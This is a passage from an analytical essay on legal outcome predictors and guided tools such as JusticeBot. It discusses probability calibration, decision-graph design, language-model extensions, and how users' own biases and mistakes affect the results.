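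Suppose a company has 100 claims like the tenant's, half of them hard, and the tool predicts that the company will win every one. The company can expect about $230,000 if it takes them all to court, compared with $200,000 if it settles them all. It benefits from the 70% success rate without knowing which claims are hard. If it did know, it could settle the hard claims, take the rest to court, and expect $255,000. The tenant has only one claim, so she can't offset a loss with a win in another case.

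The reference-class problem applies to the tenant too, because she knows things about her case that the predictor left out. Bex and Prakken call it a fallacy to stick to a general frequency when one has more specific information. Using that information is simple in the urn example, because the order of the balls determines the colour of the top one. It is less obvious what the tenant should do, because she knows that nobody inspected the pipes but probably doesn't know how much this reduces her chances.

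If she ignores the 70% and trusts her own impression, she may do worse, since even lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. It seems more sensible to start from the 70%, then ask which important facts the predictor left out and whom they favour. She only needs to judge whether the missing inspection lowers her chance by more than 7.5 percentage points, in which case she should settle.

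### Whether a probability for each case solves the problem

Many predictors give a probability for each case as well as a likely winner. If the predictor gave the tenant a 50% chance and people with clear cases a 90% chance, she could use her own figure and ignore the overall success rate.

Bex and Prakken considered this solution for judges and rejected it. A program can give a high probability to the wrong decision. It may also overstate or understate probabilities because doing so makes its predictions correct more often. Bex and Prakken conclude that a judge would be better off thinking about the case in the normal way.

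However, researchers can check a program's probabilities by measuring its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. The probabilities that Stiglitz's model gave for Supreme Court votes were off by about six percentage points on average. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the probability of a violation in 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The average gap was 16 points for Claude and 21 for GPT-5.5. The gaps might be different with a realistic mix of cases, because Saka chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, whereas about 90% of the cases in the full collection were violations.

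Xu and colleagues reduced the average gap from 24 points to 3 by rescaling their program's outputs with a single number, which they chose using separate cases. The gap was still 8 points on split votes. Unanimous decisions made up 93% of the test set, so the overall figure mostly reflects them, and the probability given to someone with a hard case would be less reliable than that figure implies.

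A predictor that gave everyone in the leak example a 70% chance would also be well calibrated overall, but the tenant would still make the wrong choice. She needs a predictor that is well calibrated among cases like hers. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that once this is clear, the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, no event has a single true probability. Every probability comes from a method that uses some information and leaves out the rest, and a method is good if its probabilities add up to something close to the actual number of successes across the cases that matter for the decision. For example, if ten claims have a 90% chance and ten have a 50% chance, about 14 of the 20 should succeed.

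This answers the philosophical worry that there must be one correct group for Roy or the tenant, but in practice somebody still has to identify the hard cases and collect enough of them to check the probabilities. Bex and Prakken make the same point about testing a predictor on different types of cases. They think it is a good idea in theory, but sorting cases by what matters legally already requires a model of the relevant legal reasons. Many of the groups would also be too small for reliable figures, as with the 112 split votes.

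Roth and colleagues describe a way to reconcile two predictors without finding the one correct group. Suppose the predictors are about equally accurate overall, but one gives each of 200 leak claims a 70% chance of success and the other gives each 50%. If the claimants won 104 of those cases, or 52%, the first predictor was clearly too optimistic about them. Its designers can correct it for that group, then look for another group where the two predictors disagree. Roth and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this process soon makes the two predictors agree on almost everyone.

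Agreement doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are true for each individual. The results would look much the same whether each of the 200 claimants had about an even chance or half were certain to win and half were certain to lose. But a litigant can at least challenge a probability by showing that it doesn't match the outcomes of a large group of similar cases. Roth and colleagues suggest devoting more time and human expertise to the few people on whom the predictors still disagree.

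Some programs use selective prediction, which means they give no answer when their confidence is low. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, found that this depends on a good measure of confidence, and that larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, tuned a program based on word frequencies to answer only when it could meet a 95% accuracy target. It answered in about 14% of cases and got 96.8% of those right. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of the full set. For the rarer outcome, no violation, the program missed its accuracy target in 46% of the repeated tests. Both studies used facts from judgments, so the programs might answer even less often in real forecasts. People with hard cases, who most need help deciding whether to settle, would usually get no answer.

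Even a well-calibrated probability is less useful for a single decision than for many. A company with 100 claims that each have a 70% chance of winning can expect to win about 70 of them, but the tenant will end up with either $3,500 or a loss of $500. Höltgen thinks good calibration in the past still gives some reason to rely on a single probability, but that people who face only a few high-stakes decisions may be right to be more cautious. If losing $500 would leave the tenant unable to pay her rent, she could reasonably settle even with a 70% chance of winning.

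### Fewer errors overall or justice in each case

In a follow-up paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken ask whether judges might have a reason to rely on success rates after all. They compare the judge to a bank deciding on loans. The bank wants to limit its total losses, so it can reasonably rely on how often groups of customers repay, even if it turns away someone who would have repaid. That customer, however, wants the bank to consider their own circumstances.

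Suppose research showed that judges make fewer mistakes if they always follow a predictor than if they study each case. Bex and Prakken see no reason in principle not to follow it if the courts mainly aim to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If the aim is to do justice in the case at hand, judges should look at its particular facts. They regard the choice between these aims as a question of legal policy, and think most legal procedures currently favour the second.

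The conflict between the two aims depends partly on when one asks. Suppose judges decide 12 out of 100 cases wrongly on their own and 10 when they follow the predictor. Someone who doesn't yet know what dispute they will have might prefer the predictor, because it lowers their risk of a wrong decision. But if they later have a document that would clearly win their case, and the predictor ignores it, they will want a judge to read it.

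Using a predictor to reduce judges' errors also faces practical obstacles. A judge who always followed the predictor would very likely break the current rules of procedure, while one who treated the prediction as one consideration among several would have no clear way to combine it with the facts of the case and might lose the reduction in errors. Showing that the predictor reduces errors would also be hard, because its designers count a forecast as correct if it matches the court's decision, even if that decision was legally wrong. Researchers would need some other way to establish which decisions were mistakes.

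### Whether reasons make a forecast more useful

If a predictor gave reasons, the tenant could see which facts it had considered. If the reasons didn't mention the missing inspection, she would know she had to take it into account herself. Bex and Prakken (2020) also note that litigants can use legal reasons as arguments in court. They think judges should assess such reasons much as they would a law journal article, ignoring the predictor's success rate.

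It would be easy to assume that a forecast with better reasons is also more likely to be correct. The test of GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases, described earlier, found no sign of this. Besides the basic prompt and the one with a legal expert's steps, Raina and colleagues tried a third, for which the model worked out the steps itself from the European Court of Human Rights' official guide. The results for all three were as follows:

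| Prompt | Thoroughness (out of 5) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.95 | 82% |
| Steps from a legal expert | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps from the official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 77% |

The accuracy figures differ by only one case out of 22, but the researchers also compared 60 individual analyses. Those that reached the Court's result had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those that didn't, so the ratings barely helped distinguish correct forecasts from wrong ones. This is weak evidence that ratings and correctness are unrelated, because probably only about a dozen of the 60 analyses reached the wrong result.

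The test was also easier than a real forecast. The model received facts taken from the judgments and a list of the earlier cases the Court had cited in its reasoning. About half of the judgments may also have been in the model's training data. Despite this help, it did little or no better than the simple rule.

The expert's prompt, as the paper prints it, contains a mistake. The last step instructs the model to predict a violation if the state's interference can be defended as necessary in a democratic society, when it should say "cannot". If the model received this version, its 77% accuracy is a poor measure of how much expert guidance helps. The steps from the official guide stated the rule correctly and led to the same accuracy.

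One of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, shows how written reasons can help even if they don't make the forecast more accurate. A prison had withheld pages printed from the internet that a prisoner's family had sent, some of them about exercises for an injured ankle. With the expert's prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the prison had acted unlawfully. The Court accepted that the prison had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. The model lacked this information because it had not received the parties' arguments. The prisoner's lawyer would have known it and could have spotted the problem by reading the analysis, but not from a bare prediction.

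The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its answer. OpenAI charged for reasoning by GPT-5.4 that it did not show, and this hidden reasoning was often longer than the visible analysis. Raina and colleagues warn that a fluent analysis therefore doesn't guarantee that its reasons led to the prediction. The tenant can still check whether the reasons are good law and fit her facts, but she can't safely infer that the predictor ignored whatever they leave out.

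Bex and Prakken want researchers to test explanations directly, first by having legal experts rate whether the reasons are acceptable, and then by running experiments to see whether people make better decisions with them. They say that such studies are now rare but used to be more common, especially for programs with explicit legal rules. In a talk, Prakken gives the example of Tessec, a program that supported Dutch officials deciding on social benefits. Errors were found in 34 of 50 cases before it was introduced and in 18 of 50 afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement, but the study measured the quality of people's decisions, which a predictor's success rate does not. In the same talk, Prakken accepts that telling litigants their chances may be useful in areas with enough data and a stable set of relevant features, if the system can also prompt the user for information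 about the case.

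## How a tool guides a user through legal criteria

JusticeBot takes a landlord like Anne Roy through the questions a judge would have to answer in her case. It shows her how judges answered them before, but she answers them herself, and it does not estimate her chances. Legal experts do most of the work before she opens the website, by reading decisions and turning the judges' reasoning into a diagram.

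### Building the graph

The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of blocks joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier block. Westermann chose this form because a judge moves from one question to the next and doesn't need to return to a settled one. A criterion block contains a question for the judge, such as whether the tenant is frequently late with the rent, along with a plain-language explanation and the possible answers. A conclusion block contains a legal result, such as "the lease can be terminated", and the reason for it.

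The experts start with the legislation but check it against past decisions, because judges often consider factors that the legislation does not mention. In bedbug cases, for example, judges also consider whether the landlord reacted quickly and diligently and whether the tenant cooperated. A tenant who had read only the Civil Code would not know to keep proof that they let the exterminator in.

The expert tests the graph against each further decision by following the judge's reasoning through the blocks, and adds any step that judges regularly take but the graph lacks. The expert leaves out rare arguments, so a user with an unusual defence won't find it in JusticeBot. Westermann gives the example of a tenant who says the rent was late because the landlord stole the tenant's money. Westermann expects such cases to be less common in the frequent, fairly simple disputes that the method is meant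 for.

The experts also attach short case summaries to the blocks. At a criterion block, a summary gives the judge's finding on that criterion and the facts behind it, so one decision can supply summaries for several blocks. At a conclusion block, it gives what the judge ordered. For criterion blocks, Westermann recommends ordinary cases over famous precedents, and cases that differ from each other, since a tenant with rats would get little help from five summaries about cold flats.

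JusticeBot uses machine learning to help the experts find these cases. The software converted about 1.8 million sentences from the housing tribunal's decisions into lists of numbers, giving sentences with similar meanings similar numbers. It then suggests the 100 sentences closest to each criterion, so a search for tenants who "often" pay late also finds decisions with the word "frequently". The experts decide which suggestions to use, and no trained model assesses the user's case.

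### Anne Roy's route through article 1971

Westermann draws a separate graph for each of the two grounds in article 1971, rent over three weeks late and frequent lateness that causes serious prejudice. Joined together and slightly simplified, the graphs look like this:

| Block | Type | Content | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criterion | Is the tenant late with the rent now? | Yes: 2. No: 5 |
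| 2 | Conclusion | The tenant must pay the outstanding rent | 3 |
| 3 | Criterion | Is the rent more than three weeks late? | Yes: 4. No: 5 |
| 4 | Conclusion | The lease can be terminated because the rent is over three weeks late | End |
| 5 | Criterion | Is the tenant frequently late with the rent? | Yes: 6. No: 8 |
| 6 | Criterion | Does the landlord suffer serious prejudice as a result? | Yes: 7. No: 8 |
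| 7 | Conclusion | The lease can be terminated because of frequent lateness | End |
| 8 | Conclusion | The lease cannot be terminated for late rent | End |

As Westermann and Benyekhlef describe it, the website moves through a graph by three rules:

1. At a criterion block, show the question, the explanation and any past cases. Follow the arrow for the answer the user selects.
2. At a conclusion block, store the conclusion and go straight to the next block.
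3. If there is no next block, show the user every stored conclusion, with the outcomes of the past cases attached to it.

These rules involve no estimates, so a legal expert who can't program can still trace which answers lead to which text.

Roy says that she is a landlord and picks late rent from a list of problems. Marc Côté owes nothing now, so she answers "no" at block 1 and goes straight to block 5. There she can read up to five cases in which the judge found the tenant frequently late and up to five in which the judge did not. In one case, seven late payments in twelve months counted as frequent, but in another, two in three months did not.

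Côté was late five times in twelve months, a number between those of the other two tenants. But the tenant with two late payments in three months was late at a higher rate than the one with seven in twelve, so the judges may have cared more about how long the pattern had lasted. Roy has to work this out for herself, perhaps by reading the full decisions. She decides that a judge would probably call Côté frequently late and answers "yes".

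Block 6 is harder for Roy to answer because the landlord in one of Westermann and Benyekhlef's sample summaries could not cover the mortgage for a month, while Roy covered hers, but only by borrowing. Tribunal members have accepted borrowing on a line of credit as serious prejudice, so if one of the summaries describes such a case, she can answer "yes" with more confidence.

She reaches block 7, and the website tells her that, based on her answers, she may have the right to end the lease. Below this, it shows the outcomes of past cases with the same conclusion. In some of them, the judge ended the lease. In others, the judge ordered the tenant to pay on the first day of each month from then on, which article 1973 allows even if the landlord has proved everything that article 1971 requires. The website shows past outcomes partly for this reason, since the rule in article 1971 would lead Roy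 only to "the lease can be terminated".

The last page lists possible next steps, such as talking to a lawyer, negotiating with Côté or filing a claim. Roy can also go back and answer "no" at block 6 to see what happens if the judge is not convinced of the harm.

Westermann and Benyekhlef think the past outcomes could help users negotiate, because they show what each side might get if talks fail. If judges sometimes order punctual payment instead of ending the lease, Roy could offer Côté a written agreement to pay on the first of the month, and neither of them would have to attend a hearing.

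### Why the answers are a hypothesis about the judge

Westermann and Benyekhlef treat a user's answers as a hypothesis about what a judge would find, so Roy's "yes" at block 5 doesn't settle whether Côté is frequently late in the legal sense. The answers and the findings in each past decision both trace paths through the graph, so they can be compared. Westermann and Benyekhlef describe the tool as a kind of search engine, in which the hypothesis is the query and the results are the outcomes of cases where judges reached the same conclusions.

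FactorBot, the outcome predictor that JusticeBot replaced, asked users only for facts. That would be easier for users, but Westermann found it hard to compare a tenant's facts with a judge's, because laypeople and judges may describe a situation at different levels of detail and even simple-looking facts can take judgment to establish. The software can compare legal criteria directly.

Westermann considered matching users only with past cases in which the judge had answered every question the same way, but found this too strict. One landlord may lose because the tenant was late only twice, and another because the lateness did no serious harm. Both cases end up at block 8, so the outcome of either is relevant to a user who arrives there. JusticeBot therefore matches cases by each conclusion separately, which also reduces the number of decisions the experts have to read.

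The disadvantage is that cases with the same conclusion can have very different facts. The cases at block 7 could include one where the tenant paid late in ten of the past eleven months. When judges ordered punctual payment instead of ending the lease, the tenant had usually paid the debt by the hearing, according to the study by Gallié and colleagues. This would be useful to both Roy and Côté, but JusticeBot doesn't sort the outcomes by whether the tenant had paid. Roy would learn of it only if a summary mentioned it or she read the decisions.

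JusticeBot also gives no forecast based on these cases, because Westermann had found forecasting unreliable with FactorBot and wanted the tool to give legal information, not advice. The cases at the criterion blocks are also a poor statistical sample, because the experts choose them to illustrate both answers, not to show how common each answer is. Roy may see five landlords who suffered serious prejudice and five who did not, although the tribunal found serious prejudice in nearly all the decisions that Gallié and colleagues analysed.

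The outcomes at block 7 have a different limitation, because they come only from cases in which the judge accepted both criteria. Suppose the tribunal has a 90% chance of finding Côté frequently late and, if it does, a 60% chance of finding serious prejudice. Suppose also that judges end the lease in 75% of cases that meet both criteria. Roy's chance of ending the lease is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 41%. If JusticeBot reported the 75%, she could easily mistake it for her own chance. JusticeBot avoids this mistake by giving no figure, but Roy still has to estimate the first two chances and combine all three herself.

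### From the launch in 2021 to 2026

The public version of JusticeBot went online on July 20, 2021. The housing tribunal had supplied its decisions, allowed the team to reuse explanations from its website and checked the content before the launch. The tool has 127 criterion blocks and 146 conclusion blocks. Tenants can use it for problems such as bedbugs, rent increases and renovations, and landlords can use it for late rent or a tenant who wants to leave early.

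In early 2023, Westermann counted 157 summaries of past cases attached to 46 of the questions, and another 165 summaries of outcomes attached to 44 of the conclusions. Most questions had no cases, though many of these, such as whether the rent is three weeks late, don't need any. Questions with cases averaged between three and four each, well below the maximum of ten.

People had used JusticeBot over 20,000 times by May 5, 2023. Almost 90% of users came from the tribunal's website, so the partnership probably increased the tool's reach a great deal. In the 60 days before that date, 65% of users were tenants, whereas landlords had brought almost 90% of the cases in the decisions that the tribunal supplied. The tool therefore seems to reach many people who rarely start a case, though usage figures don't measure whether it helped them get a better result.

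The Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal, which built JusticeBot, still described the tool as publicly deployed for Quebec housing disputes in its plans for the summer of 2026. The plans included an English version alongside the French one. Five years after the launch, a study of the tool's effect on access to justice was still a long-term goal.

### Other ways to build a guiding tool

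DataLex starts from the statute instead of from decisions. Mowbray, Greenleaf and Chung (2021), in *Law as Code*, present it as the approach to artificial intelligence of AustLII, a free online provider of Australian legal information. A developer rewrites a section of an Act with connecting words such as IF, THEN, AND and OR. According to AustLII's *Rule-based inferencing (I)*, the software then produces the questions and answers by itself. Article 1971 would become something like this:

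The landlord may have the lease terminated if the tenant is over three weeks late with the rent, or if the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result.

From this rule, the software could generate a question asking Roy whether the tenant is frequently late, so nobody would have to write one. This makes a small tool quick to build and keeps it close to the statute. DataLex also links its questions and conclusions to the legal sources, according to AustLII's *DataLex legal knowledge-base systems*. But a link to article 1971 wouldn't show Roy how many late payments count as "frequent". She would have to find and read the relevant decisions herself, unless the developer had already done so. JusticeBot takes longer to build largely because its experts read the decisions in advance.

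The rules behind a DataLex tool are easy to inspect. COHUBICOL notes that developers usually store them on a shared wiki. According to AustLII's *DataLex user interface manual*, users normally start from the page that contains the rules and any reservations the author has added. A lawyer could use that page to check whether the rules reflect the law correctly, though a layperson would probably skip it.

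The Solution Explorer is part of the procedure of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and condominium disputes, mostly online. It asks people about their problem, gives them legal information and template letters, and leads them to the right application form if they can't settle. In Quebec, Roy would have to leave JusticeBot and file her claim with the housing tribunal separately. Westermann and Benyekhlef suggest that their method could similarly become part of an online dispute resolution system.

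The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer asked users about a consumer dispute or a divorce and guided them to suitable help. A later version let separating couples work out their agreement online for a fee. It closed in 2017 because it had too few paying users to support itself, and a successor took over the online divorce service. The closure suggests that such a tool needs steady funding and an institution that sends people to it, as the housing tribunal does for JusticeBot. Because the failure was financial, it isn't evidence that guiding people through questions doesn't work.

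Researchers in Liverpool built two tools for the stage at which the European Court of Human Rights rejects most applications as inadmissible. The first, described by Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues in *Tackling the Backlog*, helps applicants fill in the application form and then recommends whether to submit it. The second helps the Court's lawyers decide whether an application is admissible.

Both tools use a tree of 87 nodes, with the result at the top, the legal issues below it, and the narrowest factors at the bottom. The user answers up to 74 yes-or-no questions, and the software uses the answers to work out the bottom factors. The questions end as soon as the answers determine the result. For example, an applicant who has already received adequate redress no longer counts as a victim, so the tool recommends not applying and gives this as the reason.

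Fourteen of the Court's lawyers tried the admissibility tool. Almost all found it useful, and most thought the explanations were easy to read. The survey covered the lawyers' opinions but not how often the tool's recommendations were right. The tool's questions are also written for people with legal training, and Atkinson and colleagues say that applicants without a lawyer would need simpler wording.

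### When the user's answers are part of the decision

The Liverpool group built a related model on the right to a fair trial. This is the predictor that Medvedeva and McBride criticized, as described earlier, for leaving a judge's questions to its users. In their view, it can't predict anything without "having part of what needs to be decided fed into it".

The admissibility tools have the same structure. The user has to answer whether the redress was adequate, a question on which an applicant and a government may well disagree and which the Court has to decide. The software then only has to apply the rule. If such a tool scored well in a test, much of its success could be due to the people who answered the questions.

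JusticeBot depends on its users in the same way. Its conclusion that the lease can be terminated follows from article 1971 and Roy's two answers, so it no longer holds if the tribunal disagrees with either answer. This is a problem only for contested questions. If the dates are not in dispute, Roy can tell whether the rent is three weeks late as well as any judge.

Medvedeva and McBride criticize claims to predict decisions, but JusticeBot is not presented as predicting them. Its users are told that the result depends on the judge agreeing with them, and they are given past cases to help with the contested questions. The objection is therefore much weaker against JusticeBot, provided those cases help people answer well. Westermann and Benyekhlef report how many people used the tool and what some of them thought of it, but not how often users' answers matched a judge's later findings.

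### What language models add

Roy has to find the questions about late rent before they can help her. Many people who selected "Other" in JusticeBot and then described their problem had one that JusticeBot covered. In *Narratives to Legal Issues with Language Models*, Westermann, Meeùs and colleagues built a feature that lets users describe the problem in their own words. If a tenant types "I am cold", the feature suggests three routes, including one for problems with heating or insulation. The tenant can see which problems the software matched to the description and ignore the suggestions if they are wrong.

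The feature uses a small language model to compare the tenant's words with descriptions that other people might give, such as "There is frost on the inside of my window", rather than with the law. With only three to nine invented examples for each issue, the three suggestions included the right route for 54.8% of users' descriptions. This rose to 93.5% after the researchers added real descriptions from other users. These figures leave out people whose problem JusticeBot didn't cover, for whom every suggestion would have been wrong. By 2026 the feature was still not in the public version, though the laboratory planned to add it that summer.

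Language models can also help the experts build the graphs. In *From Text to Structure*, Janatian, Westermann and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft a graph from the text of each of 40 articles of Quebec's Civil Code. They chose articles that made sense on their own and left out the most complicated ones. GPT-4 took about 22 seconds per article, while people with some legal education took almost five minutes. The researchers judged 16 of the 40 drafts correct and another 20 usable after a slight adjustment.

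The four judges also compared each GPT-4 draft with a human version without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's draft for 15 articles and the human version for 16, and rated the two as equal for the other nine. They preferred the human version for five of the eight hardest articles. The judges had drawn the human graphs themselves, and in five cases reading GPT-4's draft led them to notice a logical error of their own.

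Given a rule that one condition leads to a result, GPT-4 sometimes wrongly inferred that the result is impossible without that condition. This mistake would be serious in a public tool. With article 1971, it would mean telling Roy that she can't end the lease because the rent isn't three weeks late, although frequent lateness is a separate ground. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a single one would affect every user whose answers led to that step, so an expert still has to check the drafts. A graph drafted from the Code alone would also lack the steps that judges have added, such as those in bedbug cases.

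A third use is to replace the fixed screens with a conversation. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) suggests giving a language model the questions and logic of an existing online interview as a script. The model could then ask for the same information more flexibly and in the user's own language. Ordinary interviews work less well when people have to write a longer account. For example, an online form for domestic violence orders in Washington State gives applicants a large empty text box and little help filling it in.

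Lauritsen and Westermann tested whether GPT-4o could spot what was missing from 15 short invented texts. For five complaints to a landlord, it asked about every missing point. It also asked how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had responded, which were sensible questions but went against its instructions not to go beyond the listed requirements. For four of the five sales contracts, it asked for everything that was missing. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so the test doesn't show how the method would work with confused or upset users.

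*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models on questions based on 65 court cases, and the lawyers consulted for the study criticized the chatbots for failing to ask for essential facts. A list of required information can make up for this weakness of general chatbots. JusticeBot, for example, can't skip the question about serious prejudice, because its graph has no other path from block 5 to block 7.

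However, the conversation brings a new risk, because the model's questions can suggest answers to the user. The question "Did the late rent make it hard to pay your mortgage?" might prompt Roy to describe a harm that she wouldn't have thought of on her own. This could help her mention something true and important, or it could lead her to exaggerate. Lauritsen and Westermann expect some critics to call this coaching the witness.

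### Where guidance becomes prediction

Suppose JusticeBot had a language model and Roy gave it her bank records. The model could count five late payments in twelve months. It could also answer block 3 for her by calculating whether the rent is more than three weeks late. But if it answered "yes" at block 5, it would be predicting the tribunal's finding, because no calculation can show that five late payments are "frequent".

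After that, the graph would lead to the same conclusion as before, and Roy might not notice the difference. Keeping the rules separate from the language model doesn't prevent this. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the rules determine the decision, the model only explains it to the user, and another part of the program checks that the explanation matches the decision. This stops the model from giving Roy a different conclusion about his lease. But if the model supplied the answer on frequent lateness, the rules are still being applied to its forecast.

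The same is true if the model only suggests an answer for Roy to confirm. She makes the final decision, but the tool has already given her a forecast. The way it presents past cases can have a similar effect. If it picked the five cases most like hers and reported that the tenant was frequently late in four of them, it would work much like the nearest-neighbour predictors described earlier.

Atkinson and colleagues plan to have language software read the facts of an application and work out which factors at the bottom of their tree apply. This would address Medvedeva and McBride's objection that the user has to supply part of the decision, but only because the software would predict that part instead. In Quebec, the laboratory's page on JusticeBot describes an extension, JusticeBot+, that accepts photographs of damage. If the software only identifies mold in a photograph, the tenant still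 has to judge whether the flat is in "good habitable condition", but if the software makes that judgment too, it is making a prediction.

Designers who use a model to answer these questions would have to test its answers as they would any other forecast, using information that users have before the hearing. Unlike a predictor that outputs only "lease terminated, 70%", the graph would still let Roy see that the model had answered "yes" on serious prejudice, change that answer if she disagreed, and keep the rest.

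## How each design goes wrong in the user's hands

An accurate legal tool can still leave its user with the wrong idea of a case, because the user decides what to enter and what to do with the result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. It separates three questions: how well the software predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Software can predict well, and better than judges, without improving judges' decisions.

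Anne Roy, who wants to end Marc Côté's lease over late rent, most needs an answer to the third question, which is how often a person and a tool together reach the right assessment. Researchers have mostly tested outcome predictors without users, and have tested JusticeBot by asking users whether they liked it.

### Where a guided user can go wrong

Roy could first make a mistake when choosing a problem from the list. JusticeBot offers landlords both "My tenant does not pay their rent" and "My tenant is late in paying their rent". In their worked example, Westermann and Benyekhlef have a landlord with a habitually late tenant choose the first option. That option also leads to the question about frequent lateness, so the choice does no harm here.

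Many JusticeBot users don't find an option that matches their problem. Over 60 days in spring 2023, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other". The next most common choices were a rent increase for tenants (17%) and unpaid rent for landlords (20%). Westermann and Benyekhlef point out that people whose problem the tool doesn't cover spend only about 30 seconds on the website, so they lose little by trying it. People who choose "Other" even though JusticeBot covers their problem lose more, because they may leave believing it can't help them.

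Users who find the right route can still misread a criterion. The English text of article 1971 requires "serious injury", which a layperson could take to mean physical harm. JusticeBot's explanations and case summaries should prevent that mistake, but comparing cases is hard for people without legal training. *JudgmentLens* (2026) surveyed 34 laypeople who had been involved in legal proceedings, and half rated their own judgment 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty of understanding. JusticeBot's summaries are much shorter than a judgment, but users who click through to the full decision face the same difficulty.

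Highlighting the relevant passages might help. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-generated highlights and summaries of legal complaints with law students. Highlights cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Laypeople might benefit more from summaries than law students do.

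The example cases can also mislead. Most landlords in the study by Gallié and colleagues succeeded in proving serious prejudice, but if Roy sees equal numbers of landlords who succeeded and failed, she may think her chances are about even and give up.

Roy could also make the mistake of answering from what she knows instead of what she can prove. She knows that she used her line of credit because Côté paid late. Her bank statements show the borrowing, but Côté could argue that she borrowed for some other reason. If the tribunal agrees with him, her truthful "yes" on serious prejudice will have been wrong.

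Finally, the content may be out of date. If Quebec changed its rules on rent increases and nobody updated JusticeBot, the 17% of tenants who choose the rent increase route could get wrong information even if they answered carefully. An expert can correct a rule in JusticeBot as soon as the law changes, but a predictor that learns from decisions can't be updated until there are new ones.

### Why satisfied users may still be wrong

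By May 2023, 35 people had filled in the optional survey that JusticeBot offers at the end of a route. Of these, 63% said JusticeBot gave them the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% said it gave them a good understanding of the next steps, and 89% said they would recommend it.

Of the 35 people who responded, about 22 got the information they needed and 31 would recommend the tool, so at least nine would recommend it even though it hadn't given them what they needed. Westermann and Benyekhlef take this as a sign that even these users found it useful. It also means a recommendation is weak evidence that the tool worked for that person. The respondents are a tiny share of all users, and users who gave up early had less opportunity to respond.

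The larger problem is that respondents answered before any judge had ruled on their dispute. A landlord who wrongly concluded that she could end the lease would have left the website as satisfied as one who correctly concluded the same, and perhaps more satisfied than one who correctly learned that she couldn't.

People can be satisfied even when they know the result fell short. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers for the minimum they wanted to achieve in a case and later compared this with the outcome. Two thirds of the 208 lawyers who missed their goal were pleased with the outcome. Some lawyers also misremembered, as 66% of those in the study said they had achieved their goal but only 57% had.

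Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a user who wrongly predicts how a judge would apply a criterion may end up with inaccurate information. They accept this as a deliberate trade-off and note that such a user still learns about possible next steps. How often users make this mistake is unknown.

### What happens when a user must get two criteria right

Suppose that landlords like Roy judge each of the two criteria, frequent lateness and serious prejudice, correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors on the two are independent. They would then get both right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8).

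The conclusion can still be right when one answer is wrong, because article 1971 requires both criteria. If the judge would reject both and the user wrongly accepts one, the tool still concludes that the landlord can't end the lease. The results depend on what the judge would find:

| Criteria the judge would accept | User judges both correctly | Tool's conclusion is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 64% |
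| Only one | 64% | 84% |
| Neither | 64% | 96% |

In the middle row, the conclusion is wrong only if the user correctly accepts one criterion (80%) and wrongly accepts the other (20%), which happens in 16% of cases. In the last row, it is wrong only if the user wrongly accepts both criteria, which happens in 4% of cases.

Under these assumptions, landlords with a valid claim get the wrong conclusion most often. In 36% of cases, the tool wrongly indicates that they can't end the lease. Where the law requires only one of several criteria, people without a valid claim get the wrong conclusion most often.

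A user can answer a question wrongly, get the correct conclusion, and still be misled about the reason for it. Suppose a landlord whose tenant has paid late only twice answers "yes" on frequent lateness and "no" on serious prejudice. The tool correctly concludes that she can't end the lease. She may then spend time collecting evidence of harm, although a judge would reject her claim anyway because the lateness wasn't frequent.

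The 80% figure is invented, and so is the assumption that the mistakes are independent. If users who misjudge one criterion always misjudge the other too, they get both right 80% of the time. Mistakes could also be biased. A landlord who reads everything in her own favour would answer "yes" to both questions whatever the facts, so she would be right only if her claim was valid.

### Why people misjudge their own cases

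That last possibility is the most serious objection to leaving the assessment to the user. Experiments show that people who read the same material about a dispute expect different results depending on which side they are on.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997, *Creating Convergence*) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a reward for coming close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

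In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', and nine pairs failed to settle. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. The three researchers ran one of these experiments with Colin Camerer in 1995 and found that the bias caused negotiations to fail. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that other researchers replicated this work in 2019.

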